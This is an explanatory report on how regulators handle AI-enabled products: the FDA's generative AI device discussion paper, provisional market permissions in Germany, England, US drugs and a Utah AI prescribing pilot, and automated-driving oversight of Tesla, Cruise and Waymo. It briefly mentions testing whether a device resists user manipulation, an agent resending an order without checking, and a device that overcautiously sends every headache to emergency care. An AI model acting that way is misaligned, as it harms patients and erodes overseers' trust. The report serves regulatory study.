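On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about broader products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. (Generative AI produces text, images or other content, as chatbots do.) The paper contains 26 questions for public comment and is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that the paper proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the main guidance on AI devices came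 years after the FDA's first discussion paper on them in 2019.

The FDA would place each function of a device on a risk grid with two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, with four levels: it gives information that points to no particular action, gives information that directs the user to act, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause.

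Innolitics reports examples that show why both axes matter. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care, or on how to adjust insulin, ranks high even though it is only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor would rank below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower the instruction's rank. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction.

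Higher risk would require more evidence, but the FDA does not specify how much for each part of the grid. Covington notes that the FDA also does not explain how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III, or which generative AI functions count as devices.

The FDA compares its approach to benchmarking to the way medicine assesses doctors. A chatbot can't be tested on every sentence a patient might type, just as doctors aren't tested on every case they might meet, so the FDA would test a range of skills. It would test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not the underlying model alone. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups.

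| Group | Examples of what the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Does the device recognize an emergency, stay within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, and admit uncertainty? |
| Clinical proficiency | Does it know current guidelines, ask the right follow-up questions, calculate doses correctly and explain itself clearly? |
| Generalizability | Does it give consistent answers when a question is repeated or reworded, and work equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy? |
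| Agentic conduct | Does it plan within safe limits, notice when a tool fails, and stop for human approval before an irreversible step? |

Excessive caution would count as a failure too. A device that sent every patient with a headache to the emergency department would never miss a stroke, but it would waste people's time and crowd out patients who needed care.

**Clinical confirmation.** Good benchmark scores may not carry over to a busy clinic, so the FDA suggests five ways to confirm them, in order of increasing rigor:

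1. Run the device on stored data from real patients.
2. Run it alongside normal care while hiding its outputs from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Let it talk to actors trained to play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, sometimes with randomization.

Not every device would need the last of these. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers the methods reasonable and notes that makers of other devices already use them. But test criteria are supposed to follow from a design specification, and she points out that the FDA does not discuss how a maker should write one for a device whose outputs vary.

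**Agentic conduct.** The last row of the table applies to software that carries out several steps by itself. Suppose an agent is renewing a prescription when the pharmacy's system times out. A safe agent would check whether the order went through instead of sending it again and giving the patient a double supply. A test of medical knowledge would not distinguish this agent from one that resends the order without checking. The FDA proposes no separate framework for such systems, some of which may not be devices, but asks whether they need additional evaluation and oversight.

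**Changes by the model's supplier.** Many device makers rent a language model from another company, which may update it without asking them. A maker's product could then behave differently even though the maker has changed nothing. The FDA asks how makers can detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to be told about changes, and has proposed rerunning a standard test every night. If a device normally gets 98% of 500 test cases right, a fall to 96% would stand out from chance variation. The test would still miss changes in behaviour that its cases do not cover.

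The FDA also suggests that model suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information with it about their training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own submissions. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose. A company whose model serves millions of other customers may see too little benefit in filing for a few medical device makers.

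### Less evidence before sale in return for monitoring

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it more closely after sale. The maker might periodically repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether AI could do some of this monitoring.

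Innolitics argued for this trade at an FDA meeting in 2024. Its case is that a premarket study examines one version of a product, in one group of patients, months before launch. By the time doctors use the product, both the model and the patients may be different. Monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted, and it continues for as long as the product is on sale. The maker can also pay for monitoring out of revenue, whereas a large study before launch can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier clearance, but its point about changing versions is sound, and it applies more to generative AI than to an artificial hip.

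Hospitals have shown some sympathy for the idea. In late 2025 comments on an earlier FDA request, the AHA suggested that makers who submit detailed monitoring plans could get clearance more easily, according to 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment managers.

The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, which describes the advice as widely varied. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, wants the FDA to keep rigorous premarket review and also strengthen surveillance, according to a Targeted News Service headline of 2 November, so it in effect rejects trading one for the other. Groups representing doctors and hospitals were more concerned about who does the work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want technology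 companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. If monitoring fell to hospitals instead, the trade would shift costs from the companies that profit from a device to the clinics that use it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes as a way to think about risk, but objects that makers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on them. The Chamber fears that if the boundaries are sharp, a small difference in wording could bring a much heavier burden, and makers would design products to stay on the lighter side of a boundary instead of to reduce risk. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", a word that may lead users to expect more than the tests have shown. This last criticism is fair,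 because a language model may pass the same examination as a doctor and still fail at some of the related tasks the doctor could be trusted with.

Past experience suggests the trade may not work as intended. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed later data to settle some questions about effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers, while the premarket proposals seem to fit within existing ones. The FDA could therefore start asking for less premarket evidence before it has the power to enforce the monitoring meant to replace it.

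Industry may resist those new powers. MedTech Dive reported that device companies have already told the FDA its existing rules are enough for monitoring AI, while patients called for stronger reporting. If companies win both arguments, they will face lighter review and no new duty to monitor. Reporting would still depend on someone noticing an obvious failure. The AHA pointed out that the current forms have categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for a model whose accuracy is declining.

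The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, told the FDA in a letter that there are few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative AI tools in health care and how (CTA).

Even good monitoring takes time to detect a problem, and harm accumulates in the meantime. Suppose a maker promises a serious error in no more than 1% of conversations, but the true rate is 2%. Clinicians would need to review about 800 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 200 reviews a week, this would take four weeks. In that time, a device that handles 10,000 conversations a week would make about 800 serious errors, and one that handles 100,000 would make about 8,000.

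If the maker were limited to 1,000 conversations until clinicians had reviewed 800 of them, the device would make only about 20 serious errors before anyone knew the true rate. Shadow deployment could reduce that number further, because nobody acts on the hidden outputs, but it cannot show how patients respond to the device's advice.

The trade is therefore much easier to defend when use of the device is limited, reviewers can recognize its errors, and doctors can reverse the harm. With a popular chatbot that adjusts insulin, the trade would expose many patients to the device before the evidence arrived. None of the monitoring options that Innolitics lists would by itself limit sales in the meantime, or remove the device from the market if the maker reviewed too few conversations or never published the results.

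## Permission that expires unless evidence arrives

A time-limited permission lets a company sell a product, or collect payment for it, before the evidence is complete. The regulator names the evidence it wants and sets a deadline. If the evidence does not arrive in time, the permission ends. Lee and colleagues proposed this for AI devices. The FDA has suggested lighter premarket review in exchange for closer monitoring, and Lee and colleagues' proposal would add a penalty for missing evidence.

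An ordinary permission lasts until the regulator can show that something is wrong, so a company loses nothing if nobody studies its product. If the permission has an expiry date, the company needs a study to keep the product on the market. The date also limits how long people pay for a product that does not work. It does little to protect them from sudden dangers, because a seriously defective product can hurt people throughout a two-year trial unless someone is also watching for harm.

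### Germany's provisional list of health apps

Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe health apps, such as a course for insomnia, and public health insurers pay for them. The federal device agency, BfArM, has three months to check each app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence of benefit. An app in a low risk class can join the list of prescribable apps before its maker has proved that it helps patients. The maker then has 12 months, or 24 at most, to supply the proof. If it doesn't, BfArM should remove the app. Makers of apps in the higher risk class IIb must prove the benefit before their apps can join the list.

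Even for provisional entry, applicants must already have study data that clearly suggest a benefit, according to the app makers' association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung (2025).

The insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), reports what had happened to all 74 listed apps by the end of 2025:

| Outcome | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional, later permanent | 34 |
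| Provisional, still on trial | 10 |
| Provisional, later removed | 16 |

Of the 50 apps that had finished their trial period, 16 (32%) had therefore lost their place. About one in five of the 34 that became permanent did so with a narrower scope. The insurers say the 16 removed apps failed to prove a benefit, but McKinsey (2025) counted ten removals by mid-2025 and found that four were at the maker's request. Those four are hard to interpret, since a maker may withdraw an app because its trial went badly or because too few doctors prescribed it.

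The scheme has also produced stronger studies than American device clearance usually does. *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), from Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, says that the makers of all permanently listed apps submitted randomized trials. Such trials are very rare among American AI devices, though most of those devices read images rather than treat patients. It is less clear whether the German results hold in everyday care. Peter Kolominsky-Rabas, who co-wrote a review that the science news service idw reported, said that if they do not, the measured effectiveness is in serious doubt.

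The deadline has been less firm than the law suggests. The most expensive app on the list stayed on trial for 29 months. A migraine app called sinCephalea joined in October 2022, and BfArM removed it after 24 months for lack of a proven benefit. Its maker went to court and won an interim order that put the app back. The insurers went on paying €690 per prescription until a higher court's decision led to the app's removal in January 2026, more than three years after it entered. (The table ends in December, so it presumably counts sinCephalea among the ten apps still on trial.)

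### Payment as the thing that expires

An app that leaves the German list can stay on sale, but the public insurers no longer pay for it. Few patients would buy it themselves, so ending payment has almost the same effect as a ban. The amount insurers pay also determines how much a company gains by delay.

In the first year the maker sets the price, which has ranged from €119 to more than €2,000. The average is now €544, compared with €227 for a quarter's use of apps whose prices insurers have negotiated. The negotiated price applies from the 13th month, but negotiations begin only after the trial ends, so insurers pay the maker's price until then and claim back the difference. If the app fails, its maker must normally repay everything it received from the 13th month on, but keeps the first year's money.

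Suppose an app sells 5,000 prescriptions a year at €544, earning its maker €2.7 million in each of the first two years. If the app then fails, the maker owes the second year's €2.7 million, which it has probably spent on salaries and the trial. By the end of 2025, nine makers had declared insolvency. One of them, the maker of sinCephalea, may owe the insurers more than €10 million.

GKV-Spitzenverband estimates that insurers paid almost €8 million in first-year fees for apps that later failed, about 2% of the €400 million they have spent on all apps. That seems a modest price for finding out which apps work. Repayment claims against the makers of removed apps are a bigger problem, with more than €25 million at risk. The insurers want to abolish provisional listing, which would benefit them financially. A smaller change would deal with most of the unpaid debts. Insurers could hold back part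 of the price from the 13th month and release it if the trial succeeds.

The scheme has one rule linking payment to scale. It caps the maker's price once an app passes 2,000 prescriptions in its first year, with tighter caps for apps still on trial, especially above 10,000 prescriptions. So an unproven app earns less per patient as it spreads. Oddly, apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt from the caps.

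Germany is also moving towards payment by results. From January 2026, price agreements must tie part of the price to how well the app performs, but under the health ministry's draft, makers would not start submitting the relevant data until April 2027. Insurers and makers, who usually disagree, both call the plan needless bureaucracy.

### Early use in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments and devices to use. Its early value assessments (now also called early-use assessments) cover products that could meet a national need but still lack evidence. NICE can recommend that hospitals use such a product while they collect the missing data.

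NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026) set the terms in March 2026 for assessing whether the health service should adopt these tools early. The tools must already have regulatory approval for use in the UK, so NICE is not deciding whether companies may sell them. NICE scheduled consultation on its draft guidance for August 2026 and final guidance for 12 November.

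Some of the missing evidence concerns particular groups of patients. The NICE *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026) raises the possibility that a tool works less well for people underrepresented in its developer's data. For example, Black men have a higher risk of prostate cancer than white men, but a study with few Black patients could report excellent average accuracy even if the tool worked poorly for them. A useful evidence requirement would therefore set a minimum number of patients from each group.

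NICE has less power at the deadline than BfArM. Early-use guidance doesn't guarantee funding, and hospitals may buy an approved tool without that guidance, so they could also keep a tool that NICE stopped recommending. Hospitals may also adopt a tool before NICE has assessed it. In October 2025, months before NICE settled its terms, Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025) reported that NHS England was funding a pilot of one tool, Pi, at up to 15 hospitals. The pilot could supply some of the evidence NICE needs, but it will also leave hospitals with schedules built around a tool that NICE might decide against.

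### Accelerated approval of drugs

Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on the drug's effect on a marker, such as tumour size, that probably predicts a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to see whether patients live longer or feel better. Unlike the German listing, which has a maximum length, the approval lasts until the FDA withdraws it or the company gives it up.

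The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 104 drug applications had incomplete confirmatory trials as of May 2022. For 35 of these, at least one trial was past its planned completion date, in four cases by between five and nearly 12 years. The other 69 were on schedule, many probably because they were new. MedPath's *FDA Watchdog Report Reveals One-Third of Accelerated Approval Drugs Lack Confirmatory Trial* reports that 70 of the 278 accelerated approvals up to then came in 2020 and 2021. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of the 278. For the remaining half or so, trials had presumably confirmed the benefit.

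From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on 18 drugs with overdue trials, or about $250 million per drug per year. A company has little reason to hurry a trial that might end that income.

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how slowly an approval can end. The FDA approved it in 2011. The confirmatory trial finished 64 months late, and its results, published in 2019, showed no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and the approval did not end until April 2023. By then, doctors had prescribed the drug for 12 years, including four years after the trial results were published.

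Expert advisers sometimes support keeping a drug's approval even after its confirmatory trial fails. MedCity News reported that in 2021 an FDA committee reviewed six approvals of cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials had not shown the expected benefit, and voted to keep four. This can be reasonable, since a trial may fail because of its design, and patients with few other options may prefer an uncertain drug to none. But a company that expects such a vote will not take the original deadline very seriously.

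In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and required companies to report on progress every six months, according to RAPS. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA first completed it with melphalan flufenamide, a blood cancer drug, and took about seven months from its proposal in July 2023 to its final decision, compared with 30 months for Makena. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the company had already stopped selling melphalan flufenamide in the United States.

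Starting a trial early matters because approval makes it harder to run. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a study that might assign them to something else. In CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*, FDA cancer officials advise companies to start trials before approval. Trials of any popular product would face the same problem, because a control group has to go without it.

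The reform did not address prices. AJMC's *Price Caps During Accelerated Approval Would Help Address Financial Toxicity for Patients* (2025) presents Chelsee Jensen's case for capping the price until the benefit is confirmed. A cap would make delay less profitable without taking the drug from anyone, and the German figures suggest the cap should apply from the first day.

### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

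On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Adults pay $4.99 a month, answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. State law normally requires a licensed professional to prescribe, but an agreement with two state agencies relaxes that requirement.

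ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

1. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches them.
2. The system then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a human.

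To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before late December.

These targets are easier to pass than they look. If physicians agreed with 93% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, it would still reach 95% in a group of 100 about 29% of the time. A clean safety record is even weaker evidence. By the rule of three, no serious adverse events in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 3%, and none in 500 with a rate as high as 0.6%. Acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so a mediocre system would probably pass the safety target too.

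**What the sample can detect.** Suppose the service grows to 2,000 prescriptions a month, so that a physician reviews 200, and that one prescription in 1,000 contains a serious mistake that the patient does not notice. The chance that a month's sample includes such a mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. On average the physician would find the first one after five months, by which time about ten patients would have received a bad prescription. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the physician would need to review 3,000 prescriptions, which would take 15 months, but the pilot lasts 12.

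The same sample would readily reveal a general decline. If agreement fell from 96% to 92%, disagreements would double from about eight a month to 16, and the physician would probably notice within a month or two. With only 200 prescriptions a month, the sample would shrink to 20 and expected disagreements would rise from 0.8 to 1.6, which nobody could distinguish from chance. The number of cases reviewed therefore matters more than the percentage reviewed, and a regulator should set a minimum.

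ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the third-stage reviews as weekly, not monthly. Weekly reviews of the same share of cases would reveal a problem up to a few weeks earlier, but would not make a rare mistake more likely to appear in the sample.

A physician can also agree with the AI when both are wrong. If a patient leaves a pregnancy off the questionnaire, a physician who reads the same answers may approve the same unsuitable cream. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients, which may find more of these errors than physician review of the sample does.

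The arrangement seems proportionate for mild acne, since a patient who develops a rash can stop using the cream. It would be much harder to defend for a drug that can damage the liver without symptoms. Utah's officials seem wary of relying on samples. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft law that the state's AI office posted on 24 November does not count sampling, or any check after the patient receives the output, as "meaningful review". Under the draft, systems that prescribe without such review could operate only under temporary agreements, and patients could sue their developers for malpractice.

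However, Utah cannot waive federal law. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began.

### When an expiry date is credible

The four schemes differ most in what happens if the deadline passes and no official does anything.

| Scheme | What the company gets early | Deadline | If nobody acts |
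|---|---|---|---|
| German app list | Payment by public insurers | 12 months, at most 24 | The app stays listed until BfArM removes it |
| NICE early use | A recommendation to hospitals | Varies | Hospitals can go on using the tool |
| Accelerated approval | Permission to sell a drug | Agreed for each trial | The drug stays on sale |
| Utah pilot | Relief from state licensing rules | 12 months, extendable | The relief ends |

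Only Utah's permission expires automatically. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the relief lasts 12 months from launch unless the state extends it. The office cannot grant such relief without the agency that licenses professionals. Officials who are busy, short of staff or afraid of a lawsuit will tend to do nothing. Such inaction kept Makena on the market, but it would end Utah's pilot.

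But automatic expiry achieves little if extensions are routine. The targets that ABC News reports cover moves between stages, but not what Nolla must show to continue after October 2027. Without such a test, the decision to extend may depend on how many customers would complain if permission ended. Germany's law is stronger on this point because it states what the maker must prove, although a court can delay the consequences.

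Dependence makes any deadline harder to enforce. A German app prescription usually covers 90 days, so when an app leaves the list, current patients can finish their course and later patients can start with another treatment. A cancer patient who is doing well on a drug has much more to lose if it is withdrawn. A hospital that has hired fewer radiologists because of an AI tool cannot make up the shortfall in a week. Products are therefore best tested before people come to depend on them, which favours a short first deadline and a limit on the number of users until the evidence arrives. Users also need to know that the permission is provisional. GKV-Spitzenverband found that some makers advertised apps as clinically proven while the apps were still on trial.

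Letting people outside the company and its sponsoring agency object early also helps. In an earlier pilot, an AI system renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April 2026 about that pilot and about how late it had heard of the agreement. By then the pilot was running. For the acne pilot, the state included board members in the planning.

### Will companies invest under a provisional permission?

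In Germany, at least, many companies have built products that they could lose the right to sell in a year, though that risk may make others hesitate. The health ministry (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit) counted more than 200 makers that had applied since 2020, and 60 of the 74 listed apps entered provisionally. Oviva already had an obesity app on the list when it provisionally entered a second one, for high blood pressure, in January 2026 (Oviva, 2026).

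A provisional permission is worth less to a company than a permanent one, but if the regulator would otherwise make the company wait two years for trial results, the company can start earning revenue two years earlier. The FDA's accelerated pathway has attracted drug companies for the same reason, and RAPS reported that industry supported the 2022 reform and wanted firm enforcement.

Germany's figures are not conclusive, because the scheme attracted applicants partly by letting them set their own prices in the first year. A scheme with lower prices might attract fewer. New listings also fell to six in 2025, fewer than the seven removals, and the nine insolvencies may have put off investors.

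Part of the risk comes from the regulator. The device makers' association BVMed complains that some of the evidence requirements are opaque or very high. An investor can estimate the odds that an app will beat usual care in a trial of 300 patients, but not that it will meet a standard the agency explains only after the trial. A regulator can remove much of this uncertainty by agreeing on the outcome measure, the number of patients and the deadline before the product enters the market.

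Some companies will still stay away, but patients lose nothing if those companies suspect their products would fail the trial. Patients lose out when a small company has a good product but can't afford a study. Income during the provisional period can help such a company pay for one. Even at the average negotiated price of €227, 5,000 prescriptions a year would bring in about €1.1 million, which could cover much of the cost of a modest app trial but would fall far short of the cost of a cancer drug trial.

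## Automated driving: sale without approval, crash reports and recall by update

A car maker needs no federal permission to sell a new model in the United States. Under self-certification, which dates from a 1966 law, the maker itself declares that the car meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and acts on defects once cars are on the road. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but include no driving test for software. A company can therefore send new driving software to a million cars overnight without first showing a regulator how well the software drives.

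When NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to a more thorough engineering analysis. It can order a recall, though makers nearly always agree to one first, as makers of medical devices do. It can also open a recall query, a public inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem.

States have more say over driverless cars because they decide who may drive on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (use by the public). A second state agency decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV's permits limit where and in what conditions the cars may drive, so a company can begin in a few neighbourhoods and apply to expand. The DMV can narrow or suspend a permit immediately if it finds a danger to the public.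 None of these rules apply to systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a person is supposed to watch the road.

### What companies must report

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. At first, a company had one day to report a crash that killed someone or sent them to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag, or left a vehicle needing a tow. Companies reported less serious crashes involving driverless cars once a month.

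Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, towing alone no longer triggers a report for driver-assistance systems, and companies can leave out driverless crashes that cause only slight property damage. The amendment also extended the one-day deadline to five days. On 23 January 2026, for example, a driverless taxi from Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

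As with device reports, raw counts cannot show which company's cars are safer. That comparison also requires knowing how far the cars drive, and the order does not make companies report mileage. A company with 20 crashes over two million miles has five times the crash rate of one with 100 crashes over 50 million. Some companies also detect crashes automatically over a mobile connection, while others may learn of one only when a customer complains, so a company that detects more of its crashes looks less safe. The public sees even less than NHTSA does because the federal records are redacted, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from them about these deaths.

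The order also covers only crashes. A driverless car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not trigger a report, just as a hospital need not report a device malfunction that harmed nobody. NHTSA learned of Waymo's trouble with school buses from a news story about one car in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

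### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes its review of 956 crashes. It set aside 489 of them because, for example, the data were too thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. This is another reason to distrust raw counts. The other 467 fell into three groups:

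- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it more than they should and did too little to keep them attentive.

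On 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that enlarged the warnings on some models, checked drivers' attention more strictly in two situations, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. It also offered a simpler way to switch Autopilot on and off, so that drivers would be less likely to think it was steering when it was not.

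NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes, of the same three types as before, in cars that already had the update. The agency's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), gives two more reasons to doubt the update. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The simpler control was also off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who switched it on could switch it off again, even while driving.

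Twenty crashes in four and a half months do not prove that the update failed, because there might have been 40 without it. To find out whether it helped, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. If updated cars crashed half as often per mile, the update probably helped, although some of the difference may be due to careful owners installing it first.

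NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, had the update by the end of 2025. Few recalls that require a garage visit come close to that rate. But the figure counts only installations and doesn't measure whether the update worked.

NHTSA has since faced the same question about another Tesla update. In March 2026 it upgraded an inquiry into whether Tesla's software detects when its cameras cannot see well, and it plans to examine both the updated detection system and six recent incidents (NHTSA, 2026). In July 2026 the agency closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas after about four years, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

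### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under state permits. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. It braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said Cruise had shown them video only up to the first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to show all of it but that poor internet connections had probably interrupted it in some meetings with regulators. Staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud, relying on the video to show it.

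The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to update the software that controlled how they behaved after a collision, but the DMV did not restore the permits on the basis of the update alone.

Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first reports under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. In 2024 it agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million for the omission, and paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxi business that December.

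The two fines were small for a company that had spent billions of dollars. Losing the permits mattered far more, and the DMV could suspend them without first proving that the software had a defect. Philips's breathing machines, by contrast, stayed on sale for years while the company withheld thousands of complaints. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Cruise crash happened on a city street with witnesses and cameras, while any harm from Philips's foam was invisible.

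### Waymo and the school buses

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the movements of other road users. The cars already had a rule to keep out of the way of buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly registered itself as blocking the bus, and drove on while children might still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, gives the sequence:

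1. In mid-September, the software reached most of the fleet.
2. On 22 September, a car made the first known error of this kind.
3. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such incidents were increasing, found the cause and wrote a correction.
4. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars.
5. On 10 December, it filed the recall.

Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first known error and more than three weeks before it filed the recall. It owns all its cars, so it did not have to find customers or persuade them to install the update. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

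The incidents continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, used its bus cameras to count 19 violations by Waymo cars that autumn. Five came after Waymo reassured the district about its software in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five could have involved cars still waiting for the update. That delay does not explain later incidents, and Education Week (2026) reports that the count had reached 23 by January.

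One of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a message asking a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while pupils were boarding. A software correction to the car's predictions could not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

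The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo on 24 November whether the company had done so or planned to. The district, which had no permit it could suspend, was still asking in January.

NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026, nearly a year after Waymo finished the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency had by then found that most of the incidents it knew of occurred after the update. The query covers 2,895 cars and has not concluded. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, later changes may have solved the problem, though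 schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires a witness or a camera.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo has also argued its updated cars handle school buses better than people do. This is plausible, since five human drivers passed the same bus in the January incident. But a software fault can affect far more cars than one driver's mistake, and Waymo's August release put the same fault into thousands.

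### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with roadworks. In April 2026 six of them drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes, but on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. It then halted freeway service and wrote new software, which it installed between 16 and 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo began to restore freeway service on 25 June.

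The new software did not solve the problem either. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, another car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. None of the closed-lane incidents led to a collision or injury, but a car that enters a closed lane at speed could hit construction workers.

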